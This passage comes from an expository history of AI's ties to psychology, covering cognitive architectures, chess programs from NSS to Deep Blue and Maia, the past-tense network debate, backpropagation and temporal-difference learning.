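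He does think the theory of heuristic search has survived, because any person, animal or machine facing an unfamiliar problem has to try things, judge the results and sometimes backtrack. If he is right, the theory has survived partly because little of it is specific to people.

### Soar and ACT-R

By 1973 Newell himself was unhappy with psychology. He opened *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, his comments on the papers at a Carnegie Mellon symposium, by admiring the experiments and saying that part of him was "half distressed and half confused". He later summed up his complaint as being that psychologists were using either-or questions as substitutes for theories. They asked, for example, whether people process items one at a time or in parallel, and whether they learn in one trial or gradually. Each question led to more experiments, but the answers never combined into an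 account of a whole mind.

Newell suggested modeling the mind's overall control structure, studying one complex task completely, or building a single program for many tasks. He spent much of his time on the last idea until his death in 1992, according to Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015).

Such a program needs what psychologists call a cognitive architecture. Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, defines this as a theory of the parts of cognition that stay constant over time and across tasks. The architecture specifies which memories exist and how they store things, but not their contents, much as a building's architecture includes the rooms and doors but not the furniture.

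Newell built Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the 1980s. It uses productions to search problem spaces and then stores the result as a new rule, a process called chunking. The psychologist John Anderson developed ACT-R, which also uses productions but keeps facts in a separate memory. Each fact has a level of activation that affects how fast the program can retrieve it. Langley describes ACT-R as mainly an effort to explain psychological data. Researchers have used Soar more to build agents, including simulated fighter pilots.

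With chunking, performance should speed up quickly at first and then ever more slowly, because the program soon learns rules for small patterns, which recur often, but takes much longer to learn rules for large ones, which are rare. In a 1963 experiment by Robert Seibel, people pressed keys to match patterns of ten lights, and they were still getting faster after tens of thousands of attempts. Newell and Rosenbloom simulated the task with a chunking program that preceded Soar and got a curve of much the same shape, known as a power law. However, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort reanalyzed many practice experiments in 2000 and found that an exponential curve usually fitted individual people better. Some of the earlier agreement with the power law may have come from averaging different people's results.

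ACT-R predicts that the more facts you know about something, the longer you take to recognize any one of them, because activation spreads over all of them. In an experiment Anderson published in 1974, people memorized sentences of the form "A hippie is in the park". They took about 1.1 seconds to recognize a sentence whose person and place appeared in no other sentence, and about 1.4 seconds when each appeared in three sentences. ACT-R's equations fit this pattern well, but they did not forecast it, because Anderson had found it before he built ACT-R.

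A more recent study tested the Common Model of Cognition, an attempt by researchers on several cognitive architectures to agree on what a human-like mind needs. Rosenbloom and Forbus (2019), in *Expanding and Repositioning Cognitive Science*, report that Andrea Stocco and colleagues used it to model how brain regions influence one another, and that their model did better than traditional approaches on brain-scan data.

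Cognitive architectures gave psychologists theories that cover more than one experiment, but Ohlsson complains that they explain problem solving only as the sum of thousands of steps of about 50 milliseconds each. Precise tests need simple tasks that last a few seconds at most, so researchers stopped studying long, difficult problems.

### Why psychology turned to memory

According to Newell's history of AI's disputes, psychologists had been moving away from problem solving since the 1960s because they had discovered that they could study short-term memory and a very brief visual store separately. This gave them an exciting first diagram of the mind's components. Ulric Neisser's *Cognitive Psychology* (1967) confirmed the new direction.

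Reaction times then offered a way to look inside the components. In a 1966 experiment, Saul Sternberg had people memorize up to six digits and then say whether a given digit was among them. Each extra digit in the list added about 38 milliseconds to the response, which suggested that people check a remembered list one item at a time. Psychologists understandably preferred experiments like this, which took an afternoon and gave a numerical result based on averages, to protocols, which took weeks to analyze and described one person. But theorists later showed that some parallel processes would produce the same times, so whether people check the items one at a time or all at once was also the kind of either-or question that Newell complained about.

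AI researchers had little use for a diagram of short-term memory. Even long-term memory did not bring the fields together at first, because AI researchers wanted to represent general knowledge, such as what a bird is, while psychologists studied whether people remembered that a familiar word had been on a list. Feigenbaum and Simon's program EPAM did model human memory, but Newell notes that this line of work moved out of AI and into psychology.

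### The Cognitive Science Society

Some researchers tried to keep the fields together by founding a new one. Gentner (2010), in *Psychology in Cognitive Science*, recounts that the AI researchers Roger Schank and Eugene Charniak started the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977 with Allan Collins, a psychologist who also worked in AI. Two years later, Collins and Schank set up the Cognitive Science Society with Don Norman, another psychologist who had worked in AI. Newell and Simon gave plenary talks at its first conference.

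Gentner counted the authors in the journal's first two issues of each decade. Psychologists made up about a quarter of them in 1978 and over half in 2008. She joked that if the share doubled again, psychology would have "vanquished the other fields entirely" by 2038. The sample is small, and a growing share for psychologists doesn't by itself mean that AI researchers left. Gentner thinks psychology gained partly because it had broadened under the influence of cognitive science. But she also blames some psychologists for insisting that a theory isn't worth publishing until someone has tested its predictions on people. That would have discouraged an AI researcher with a working program and no experiment.

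The computer scientists Rosenbloom and Forbus describe the opposite standard in AI, where a theory of how to do a task must be able to do the task. Many cognitive models fail this test, since a model may predict how long someone takes to solve a problem without being able to solve it. Fitts's law, for example, uses a target's size and distance to predict how long a person takes to move a pointer to it, but it can't move the pointer. Rosenbloom and Forbus think the society's stated goal of understanding the human mind left little to distinguish cognitive science from cognitive psychology, and that researchers with other goals had less reason to stay.

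### What drove the fields apart, and whether it mattered

Langley, in *Intelligent Behavior in Humans and Machines*, a talk about AI's debt to psychology, puts more of the responsibility on AI. He lists four causes:

- Commercial success with narrow applications encouraged researchers to work on narrow problems.
- Faster processors and larger memories favored blind search and statistical methods.
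- An obsession with numerical measures led to contests over scores.
- Habits from theoretical computer science favored simple tasks for which someone could prove that a method was optimal.

These are plausible reasons for researchers to lose interest in how people think, and Wang's theorem prover was an early example of the last one. But Langley also argues that the separation damaged AI's ability to build machines with human-level intelligence, and this now looks doubtful. Language models can prove theorems, solve physics problems and hold long conversations, which are among the abilities he had in mind, and their developers made little use of research on human problem solving.

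Some engineers had argued all along that AI was better off separate from psychology. Ringle set out their case in *Psychological Studies and Artificial Intelligence* (1983), although he disagreed with it. They argued that inventing a method is often quicker than getting reliable data from people, and that experiments rarely isolate the one ability a programmer needs. They also argued that methods that suit a brain may not suit a computer, and that machines were already better than people at tasks such as theorem proving. The last point is strong for theorem proving but, like Sutton's examples, it doesn't apply to working out what someone wants.

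Specialization had advantages for training too. Rosenbloom and Forbus call it "a fool's errand" to make every student an expert in all the disciplines of cognitive science. They think it works better to train people thoroughly in one field and teach them enough about the others to collaborate. Researchers could still pursue both modeling people and building capable agents. Langley (2009), writing with Laird and Seth Rogers, pointed out that these goals are compatible and that research on architectures had served both.

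Ringle's main example of what psychology could give AI was the General Problem Solver (GPS). Newell and Simon had studied how people solve problems, and the method they found, means-ends analysis, became a basis for two decades of work on planning and robotics. Engineers could use it whether or not it described people correctly, and it kept working in their planners after Greeno's results on the hobbits-and-orcs problem had counted against it as an account of human problem solving.

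## Chess programs, from human-like search to brute force to predicting people

Newell, Shaw and Simon also wrote a chess program, which they described in 1958. Chess has exact rules, and most people at the time thought that playing it well took intelligence, so a program that played well seemed likely to reveal something about thought. It became clear only gradually that playing well and playing like a person were different achievements. For decades researchers mostly measured how well programs played, by entering them in tournaments. In 2020 a group tested whether programs played like people by measuring how often the programs chose the moves that people had actually played.

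### The 1958 program

The program, usually called NSS after its authors' initials, ran on the same JOHNNIAC computer as the Logic Theorist. It tied each move it considered to a goal, such as protecting the king or controlling the center. The Chess Programming Wiki's *NSS* reproduces a 1973 description of how it chose a move:

1. A preliminary analysis picked out the goals that mattered in the position and put them in order of importance.
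2. Each goal had its own move generator, which proposed only moves that served that goal.
3. A separate procedure checked each proposed move by following the replies to it until the position was "dead", meaning that no goal called for further moves. A position with an important capture pending, for example, was not dead.
4. If the move's value exceeded a set level, the program played it. If no move did, the program played the best one it had found.

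The last step implemented bounded rationality, since the program stopped at the first move that was good enough. The historian Ensmenger (2011) recounts in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that Newell and Simon wanted the program to make good moves for the right reasons, and valued chess programs as attempts to simulate human thought.

The evidence that NSS succeeded is thin. People who worked through its rules by hand found that, at least in the opening, it would choose moves for reasons similar to a chess player's. The Chess Programming Wiki also quotes a story that NSS beat a secretary who had learned the game an hour earlier. The story may be about a different program, though, because the program in it runs on an IBM 704 instead of JOHNNIAC.

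### Minimax on a small tree

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon distinguished two kinds of chess program. Type A examines every legal move to a fixed depth, while Type B follows only the promising ones. NSS was a Type B program. According to Ensmenger, Shannon preferred Type B because it was closer to how people play, but he gave a detailed method, minimax, only for Type A, which he expected to be slow and weak.

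Suppose White has two captures to choose from, and a program looks one move ahead for each side. It scores each final position by adding up the pieces, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3 and a queen 9.

| White's move | Black's reply | White's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Knight takes bishop | Takes the knight | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Knight takes bishop | Moves a pawn | 3 |
| Queen takes pawn | Takes the queen | 1 − 9 = −8 |
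| Queen takes pawn | Moves a pawn | 1 |

Minimax assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White. Capturing with the knight is therefore worth 0 and capturing with the queen −8, so the program captures with the knight. In a deeper tree, the program scores only the final positions and works backward, taking the lowest score wherever Black moves and the highest wherever White does.

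A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning saves work without changing the result. Once the program has found that the knight's capture guarantees 0, it can drop the queen's capture as soon as it finds the reply worth −8, because Black's other reply can't make that capture any better for White. NSS used an early form of this shortcut, but it could also stop sooner. With an acceptance level of −1, it would have played the knight's capture without examining the queen's.

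If the program searched only White's own move, it would score the knight's capture at 3, because the search would end before Black recaptured. Programmers call this the horizon effect. The NSS rule about dead positions guarded against it.

The number of possible positions grows quickly as a chess program looks further ahead. In *An Example of Human Chess Play*, Newell and Simon (1964) put the number of legal moves in a typical position at about 30. Looking two moves ahead for each side then gives about 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 positions, or roughly 800,000. The programs they reviewed examined between about 50 and about 800,000 positions.

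### What masters see

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot recorded chess players, from good club players to grandmasters, thinking aloud as they chose a move. According to Newell and Simon's summary of his data, no player seemed to consider more than a hundred different positions in up to fifteen minutes of analysis. Players may not have mentioned every position they considered, but Newell and Simon thought the true figure could be at most double. They concluded that programs searching thousands of positions were "almost certainly proceeding quite differently from humans".

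More selective programs did not match people closely either. Players returned to the same line of play several times, going deeper each time. They often judged a position by a single advantage, such as an open file for a rook, while most programs added up many factors. Players also stopped now and then to redefine the problem, which no program did.

Selective search could still be very effective on a narrow task. Newell and Simon describe a program that looked for forced checkmates by first exploring the moves that left the opponent the fewest replies. In a position from a real game, it found a combination eight moves deep after examining only 52 branches.

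De Groot had expected stronger players to search more or further ahead, but he found no large difference. Stronger players did remember positions better. After looking at a 25-piece position for about five seconds, masters and grandmasters could put 23 or 24 of the pieces back in place.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the experiment with a master, a good club player and a beginner. In positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed 16 correctly on the first attempt, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, skill made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

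The master's 16 is well below the scores de Groot reported. Chase and Simon attributed this to their use of some positions from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine new positions without that problem, the master got 81% of the pieces right, the club player 49% and the beginner 33%. The master recognized four of the nine from published games but remembered them only slightly better than the others (83% against 79%), so he was not simply recalling famous games.

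Chase and Simon proposed that players remember groups of pieces, which they called chunks. If short-term memory holds about five items, a master who remembers 20 or more pieces must be storing them in groups of four or five. To find the groups, the researchers filmed players rebuilding positions and treated a pause of two seconds or more as the boundary between chunks. Later estimates suggested that a master knows about 50,000 chunks.

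The 1973 experiment tested only three players, and part of its result did not hold up. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) corrected the claim about random boards by showing that stronger players remember those better too. This is compatible with the theory, since anyone who knows thousands of patterns will find a few of them on a random board by chance. But the contrast between real and random positions is less sharp than the 1973 experiment suggested.

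The finding was discouraging for programmers. If masters think of good moves because they recognize patterns, a Type B program needs similar knowledge in its move generators. Nobody could write down tens of thousands of patterns that players can't list.

### From tournaments to Deep Blue

The best tournament program of the early 1970s was Chess, from Northwestern University. Ensmenger writes that its version 4.0, which used minimax, won the first championships of the Association for Computing Machinery, and that programmers then almost completely abandoned Type B (selective) search. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*, however, earlier versions won the first three championships, and full-width search arrived with 4.0. If so, Chess won those championships with selective search, and its programmers switched to brute force without having lost to it in those tournaments.

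By their own account, quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki, they had "profound dissatisfactions" with their generator of plausible moves and replaced it with "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm". A faster computer makes a full-width program stronger, but it can't recover the best move if a selective program has thrown it out at the start. Minimax was also simple enough to fit in 1,024 bytes of memory, and it kept working when amateurs tinkered with it or made mistakes.

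Hans Berliner, who was evidently the master in Chase and Simon's experiment, instead wrote a program at Carnegie Mellon, CAPS-II, that reasoned about cause and effect to narrow its search. He reported in *Chess as Problem Solving* that it did certain tasks that other programs "could never be extended to do". But tournaments reward only playing well, and he also reported that CAPS-II "does not play well".

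Full-width programs kept improving. In 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, and in May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to Ensmenger, Deep Blue had 480 custom chips and evaluated 200 million positions a second, looking six to eight moves ahead on average. At that rate it could have evaluated 180 billion positions in fifteen minutes, the time de Groot's players spent on at most a hundred or two hundred.

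### Did competition waste the experiment?

Ensmenger argues that competition narrowed chess research to one algorithm, minimax, and taught researchers little about thinking. Tournaments and ratings gave AI researchers a number that went up every year, which was rare in their field, but it measured only playing strength. Minimax raised that number most reliably, so researchers refined minimax. Simon had compared chess to drosophila, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is simple and breeds quickly. John McCarthy, who had worked on chess programs, complained in 1997 that if geneticists had organized races for their flies, "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

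Engineers answer that winning was the stated goal. The Fredkin Prize was for beating a champion rather than for explaining how one thinks, and Simon himself had predicted in the 1950s that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Deep Blue achieved that goal, though later than he predicted. Even the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who was disappointed, used the engineers' old comparison with birds in 1996, saying that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings".

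This defends Deep Blue's builders better than the field, because researchers had also promised wider benefits. Rushton and Marsland (1973) reported a belief that the techniques in a master-class program would help with language processing and theorem proving. Minimax was little help with language, which has no short list of legal moves and no agreed way to score the result.

Still, Ensmenger's charge applies better to chess programs than to chess itself. While programmers were turning to brute force, psychologists learned a good deal about expertise by testing chess players, which did not require a strong program. It is also hard to know what research the tournaments displaced. NSS and CAPS-II show that researchers could write programs closer to human reasoning, but not that more work on them would have produced an accurate model of a player.

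### Measuring how human a program's moves are

By 2020 people had played over a billion games on the website Lichess, which records every move and gives each player a rating. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used these games to test how well programs predict people's moves. The "aligning" in the title refers to similarity to human behavior, not AI alignment.

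The researchers sorted games into nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, with the average Lichess player at about 1525. For each band they drew 10,000 test games. They left out the first five moves by each side, which players often memorize, and moves made with under 30 seconds left on the clock. This left about 500,000 positions per band, and in each one a program had to predict the exact move the person played.

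Two of the programs were strong engines. Stockfish, which comes from the brute-force tradition, searches a tree of moves and scores positions by rules that experts wrote. Leela is an open version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. These outputs guide a tree search.

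The third program was Maia, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built from the same kind of network as Leela with three changes:

- They trained it to predict the next move in human games, using 12 million games for each rating band and a separate network for each.
- They removed the tree search, so Maia simply gives the move its network rates most probable.
- They gave the network the previous six moves by each side as well as the current position.

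The results below show the rating band that each version predicted best and its accuracy there.

| Version | Best-predicted players | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching 1 half-move deep | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, 5 half-moves | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, 15 half-moves | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, early in training | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, strongest version | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 1200 | 50.8% |
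| Maia trained on 1300-rated players | 1400 | 51.8% |
| Maia trained on 1500-rated players | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia trained on 1700-rated players | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 1900 | 52.9% |

Maia's lowest accuracy was 46%, when the network trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. This was as good as the best result of either engine. Each Maia network was most accurate for players near the level it had trained on, and less accurate for stronger and weaker players. One middling version of Leela, by contrast, predicted 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

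Stronger programs are not always worse at predicting people. Within both engine families, the strongest version predicted best, probably because people often find good moves. Changing one thing about Maia gives better evidence that making a program stronger can make it worse at predicting people. Tree search makes a network like this play strongly, but adding a little of it lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The effect may depend on the kind of search, since *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) cites later work in which a different form of tree search improved prediction.

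The Stockfish results also illustrate that limits on thinking help to explain people only if they are the limits people have. Chess sites weaken engines for human opponents by limiting how far ahead they search, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg describe as imposing a kind of bounded rationality. Every version of Stockfish predicted strong players better than weak ones, although a shallow Stockfish should have predicted weak players best if they were limited in the same way. A search five half-moves deep covers every capture within that range, while a beginner can overlook one that is available immediately.

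Maia is only weak support for Chase and Simon's theory, even though it picks a move from the position without working through replies. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out search because it made the predictions less accurate, not because of the psychology of chess. They also used fairly quick games, in which people have little time to calculate. Maia predicts many human mistakes, but it doesn't explain how a player arrives at them. A better test of the resemblance would compare the patterns its network detects with the chunks that players remember.

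### After Maia

Because the original Maia networks were trained separately, their predictions could be inconsistent from one skill level to the next. One network might predict that players at a certain level would find the right move, the next that slightly better players would blunder, and the third that still better players would find it. Tang and colleagues replaced them with a single network, Maia-2, which receives the ratings of both the player and the opponent. Averaged over three broad skill groups, Maia-2 correctly predicted 53.25% of moves, compared with 51.39% for the best original Maia, 44.53% for Leela and 40.43% for Stockfish.

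Maia-2 is only slightly more accurate than the original networks, but its predictions are much more consistent across skill levels. In 27% of sampled positions, the probability it gave the correct move rose steadily with player skill, compared with 1% for the original networks. This consistency matters for teaching because a tutor needs to know what a player could plausibly learn next.

Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025) made a larger claim in *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*. They trained simple models on only 5,000 games, using hand-built features such as whether a move helps control the center. The models scored between 80% and 84%, compared with 47% to 53% for Maia. There are two problems with reading this as evidence that theory beats data.

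First, the features came from chess textbooks, not from psychology. They describe what players are taught to do, which may well help with the openings of players rated 1200 to 1600, the only games in the study. Second, the scores seem to measure different things. The new models judged, one move at a time, whether a person would play it. The data was balanced between moves that people had and had not played, so guessing would get about half right. Maia's figures look like its usual scores for naming the exact move out of all the legal ones, which is far harder. When Skidanov and colleagues instead had their models estimate how likely each move was, the models could not match Maia.

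Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) give better evidence that knowing the player can matter more than knowing chess. In *Modeling the Centaur*, they paired a Maia network with a Leela network of about equal strength, and a "manager" chose between their moves whenever the two disagreed. Against a fixed opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, Maia alone averaged 0.40 and Leela alone 0.35. The team averaged at most 0.50 with a strong version of Stockfish as manager, although that engine would have scored 0.94 playing by itself. The team reached 0.54 with a manager that had learned only from the results of the team's games.

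Stockfish probably did worse because it valued each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, so it could choose a sacrifice that its partner couldn't follow up. When Leela was stronger than Maia, however, Stockfish was the better manager while the gap was small, and neither manager improved on Leela alone once the gap was wide enough. Maia stood in for a person throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that real players would benefit.

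### Human data more than human theory

In chess, the better model of human play came from human games rather than from a cognitive theory. This partly fits Sutton's "bitter lesson" that learning from data beats built-in knowledge, but the result depended on the kind of data. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that 12 million games of self-play are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength. When they trained a similar network on the same number of human games, it played worse but predicted people's moves much better.

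Maia's developers also avoided the problem Shah and colleagues had in telling a person's goal from their mistakes, because chess players nearly always want to win. The developers could therefore count a move as a blunder if it cut the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Outside a game, a person's goal is rarely so clear, and correctly predicting their next choice, as Maia often does in chess, would not reveal it.

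## Neural networks, from psychological model to engineering method

Maia's developers reused the type of neural network in Leela, a chess engine that learned to play by two methods that came partly from psychology. Backpropagation adjusted the strengths of the connections in Leela's network, and reinforcement learning let it improve from the results of its own games. Several researchers who developed these methods in the 1970s and 1980s wanted to explain how people and animals learn. So AI kept borrowing from the study of minds long after the Logic Theorist, although most researchers who use these methods today care only about how well the resulting systems perform.

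### A revival led by psychologists

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. Each unit adds up the weighted signals it receives and turns on if the total is high enough. In 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described an early network, the perceptron, in *Psychological Review*. AI's leaders preferred programs that manipulate symbols by rules. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that all four of the field's early Turing Award winners (Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon) shared this preference. In his list of disputes, Newell wrote that an argument over performance versus learning had split AI from pattern recognition between 1955 and 1965. He also noted a "new attempt at neural systems" from 1980.

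Psychologists led much of that attempt. In 1986 David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their research group published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes that Rogers and McClelland describe as a response to the shortcomings of the symbolic approach. Geoffrey Hinton, who had studied experimental psychology before AI, was one of the main contributors. "Parallel" means that many units work at once, and "distributed" means that knowledge is stored in the pattern of weights across the whole network, so no single unit or connection holds a rule.

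### How the past-tense model learned

Children learning English often say "went" at first, then "goed", and later "went" again, so their accuracy over time follows a U-shaped curve. Many linguists took "goed" as evidence that the child had learned a rule, since the child can't have copied it from adults, who don't say it. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland tried to produce the same pattern with a network that contained no rule.

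Their network had 460 input units for the sounds of a verb's stem and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense. Each unit stood for a combination of features in three neighboring sounds. During training, the program compared each output unit with the correct past tense and made adjustments only for the units that were wrong. If an output unit was off when it should have been on, the program added 1 to the weight from every active input unit and made the output unit slightly easier to turn on. If the unit was on when it should have been off, the program did the reverse.

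A smaller network in the same chapter shows how this produces a U-shaped curve. It has eight input and eight output units. Each input pattern turns on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The regular output repeats the first two and swaps 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The one exception is 1-4-7, which stays the same.

1. The network first trains on only these two examples, 20 times each, and gets each output unit right about 90% of the time. Neither example counts as regular yet, because there is nothing for it to be regular with.
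2. It then trains on all 18 possible patterns. Eight of the nine patterns that contain a 7 strengthen the connection from input 7 to output 8. After ten rounds, the network turns 1-4-7 into 1-4-8, which is its version of "goed".
3. Once the network rarely gets the regular patterns wrong, most of the remaining corrections come from the exception. They strengthen the connections from inputs 1 and 4 to output 7, and after 500 rounds the network is nearly always right.

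Rumelhart and McClelland trained the full model on real verbs in the same two stages. It first made ten passes through ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, including "go". They then added 410 more verbs, about four-fifths of them regular, and trained the model for another 190 passes. From about the 11th pass to the 30th, the regularized forms of the common irregular verbs were stronger than the correct forms, but the correct forms then recovered.

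The model also matched some details of children's speech that it wasn't designed to match. Preschoolers most often regularize verbs like "blow", whose past tense follows no common pattern, and seldom regularize verbs like "catch", whose past tense at least ends in a "t" sound. The model's order of difficulty was similar. When tested on verbs that were not in its training data, it produced "catched" and "digged", but it also produced "wept" and "clung" as well as "weeped" and "clinged".

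### Pinker and Prince's criticism

In 1988 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published *On Language and Connectionism*, a long critique that praised the model for being precise enough to test but argued that it failed the tests. Their most damaging point was that the share of regular verbs in the training data jumped from 20% to 80% exactly when the model began to make errors. Rumelhart and McClelland had defended this jump by saying that children first learn a few common verbs, most of them irregular, and then many more. But when Pinker and Prince counted the verbs in transcripts of four children, about half were regular at every stage, including when the children's errors began.

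They also showed that a program that learns rules could produce the same dip. Suppose the program scores each past tense by multiplying the rule's strength (the number of examples behind it) by how closely the rule matches the verb. After one example of "speak/spoke", the rule drawn from that pair has a strength of 1 and a match of 0.75, so "spoke" scores 0.75. The regular rule has a strength of 2 and a match of 0.2, so "speaked" scores only 0.4. Two more regular verbs raise the regular rule's strength to 4, and "speaked" wins with 0.8. The U-shaped curve therefore can't show whether a child's mind contains rules or only connections.

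Another objection was that the model received only sounds, so it couldn't give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses. For 20 of 72 unfamiliar regular verbs, it also gave either no clear answer or a seriously wrong one, such as "membled" for "mailed". Rumelhart and McClelland had pointed out that young children don't apply rules perfectly either. Pinker and Prince answered that children grow into adults who never say "membled", and that a theory of learning has to explain that change.

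### Better networks and the same argument

Some replies relied on evidence about people. In 2002 McClelland and Patterson argued that if the regular past tense were a rule, children should acquire it suddenly and apply it regardless of a verb's sound or meaning. Children acquire it gradually, and both sound and meaning affect how they use it. The gradual acquisition is the weaker evidence against a rule, since the rules in Pinker and Prince's own example also gained strength gradually.

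In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) built a better network, using a design from machine translation that reads and writes one sound at a time. They trained it on about 4,000 verbs, keeping the mix the same throughout. It formed the past tense correctly for about 99% of new regular verbs, and when it got a new irregular verb wrong, it regularized the verb, as in "throwed". Its overall accuracy didn't follow a clear U-shaped curve, but individual verbs switched back and forth between correct and regularized forms, as they do in children's speech.

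The comparison with people was less convincing. Kirov and Cotterell gave their network made-up verbs such as "rife", whose past tense people might give as "rifed" or "rofe". Its output matched people's answers slightly better than an older rule-based program's did. But when Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater trained the same network several times for *Are we there yet?* (2019), the match varied from run to run, and the combined runs matched people less well than the rule-based program did. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compared five versions of a newer type of network with Spanish speakers on the same items, and none generalized the way the speakers did.

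*The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (Sabatelli, 2026) provides some evidence that a network can produce the U-shaped curve without a change in its training data. Sabatelli trained networks to fit a smooth curve with one stretch shifted upward as the exception. The networks partly learned the exception, slid back toward the unshifted curve and then recovered. The slide was large when exceptions made up 2.5% of the examples and almost vanished at 40%. If verbs behave the same way, this result gives the 1986 model little support, because about half the verbs children use are irregular.

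In a 1988 exchange about their critique, Pinker and Prince said they had never claimed that such networks were in principle unable to learn the past tense. They wanted to know which theory of people was true. An engineer could reasonably be satisfied with 99% accuracy on new regular verbs, but that result does little to show which theory is right. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) concluded that it was unclear who had won the debate, but that the model's core ideas had spread through the study of language.

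### Backpropagation

The past-tense network connected its inputs directly to its outputs. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams explained that such networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, which is a problem when similar inputs need different answers. A layer of "hidden" units between the inputs and outputs can form new features, but makes it less obvious which connections to change after a mistake.

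Backpropagation solves this by calculating how much each weight contributed to the error, working backward from the output. Suppose a chain has one hidden unit, an input of 1, and weights of 2 and then 3, and each unit passes on its weighted input. The output is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. If the target is 5, the output is too high by 1. A small increase in the first weight would raise the output by three times that amount, because the second weight multiplies it, while a small increase in the second would raise the output by twice that amount. The program therefore lowers the two weights in the ratio 3 to 2. With a step size of 0.05, they become 1.85 and 2.9, and the output falls to about 5.4. A large network repeats this calculation for millions or billions of weights and many examples.

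*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made backpropagation famous. Rumelhart and Williams worked at an institute for cognitive science in San Diego, and Hinton presented a related paper at the Cognitive Science Society's conference the same year. But the mathematics came from outside psychology. Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying calculation in 1970 as a way to track rounding errors, and Paul Werbos had developed it for learning in his 1974 thesis. No one knew of a mechanism in the brain that worked this way, either. Psychology contributed the motivation for building networks that form their own features, and many of the people who built them.

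### From conditioned animals to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a more direct link to psychology. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise predicted a shock, then presented the noise and a light together before the same shock. The rats learned little about the light, even though a shock followed it every time. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this in 1972 with a rule in which animals learn only from surprise:

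ΔV = αβ(λ − V_total)

V is how strongly a signal predicts the outcome, and ΔV is how much that changes on one trial. V_total is the sum of the predictions of all the signals present, λ is the strength of the actual outcome, and αβ sets the speed of learning. In Kamin's experiment, the noise already predicted the shock fully, so λ − V_total was zero and the light gained no predictive strength.

The rule treats a whole trial as one moment. It can't explain why, as Ivan Pavlov had found, a dog will respond to a signal that came only before another signal and never directly before food. Richard Sutton, whose first degree was in psychology, and Andrew Barto worked on this problem in papers for psychologists as well as engineers. Their temporal-difference rule updates a prediction at each moment within a trial:

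V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the reward expected from situation s onward, r is the reward that arrives next, and V(s′) is the value of the following situation. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The part in square brackets is the prediction error. A situation can therefore gain value just by leading to a valuable one.

Suppose a light comes on, then a tone sounds, then food worth 1 arrives. All values start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1.

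| Trial | Error for the light | Light's new value | Error for the tone | Tone's new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 + 0 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.875 |

The tone's values match those the Rescorla–Wagner rule would give for a tone alone (with αβ = 0.5 and λ = 1). The light gains no value on the first trial, because the tone has none yet, but then its value starts to rise toward the tone's.

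Engineering contributed too. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had already adjusted its score for a position toward the scores of later positions, and in the 1950s Richard Bellman, working at RAND, had developed the mathematics of valuing sequences of decisions. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM combined the temporal-difference rule with backpropagation in TD-Gammon. The program learned backgammon by playing itself and came close to the best human players, and this success did not depend on whether people learn the game that way.

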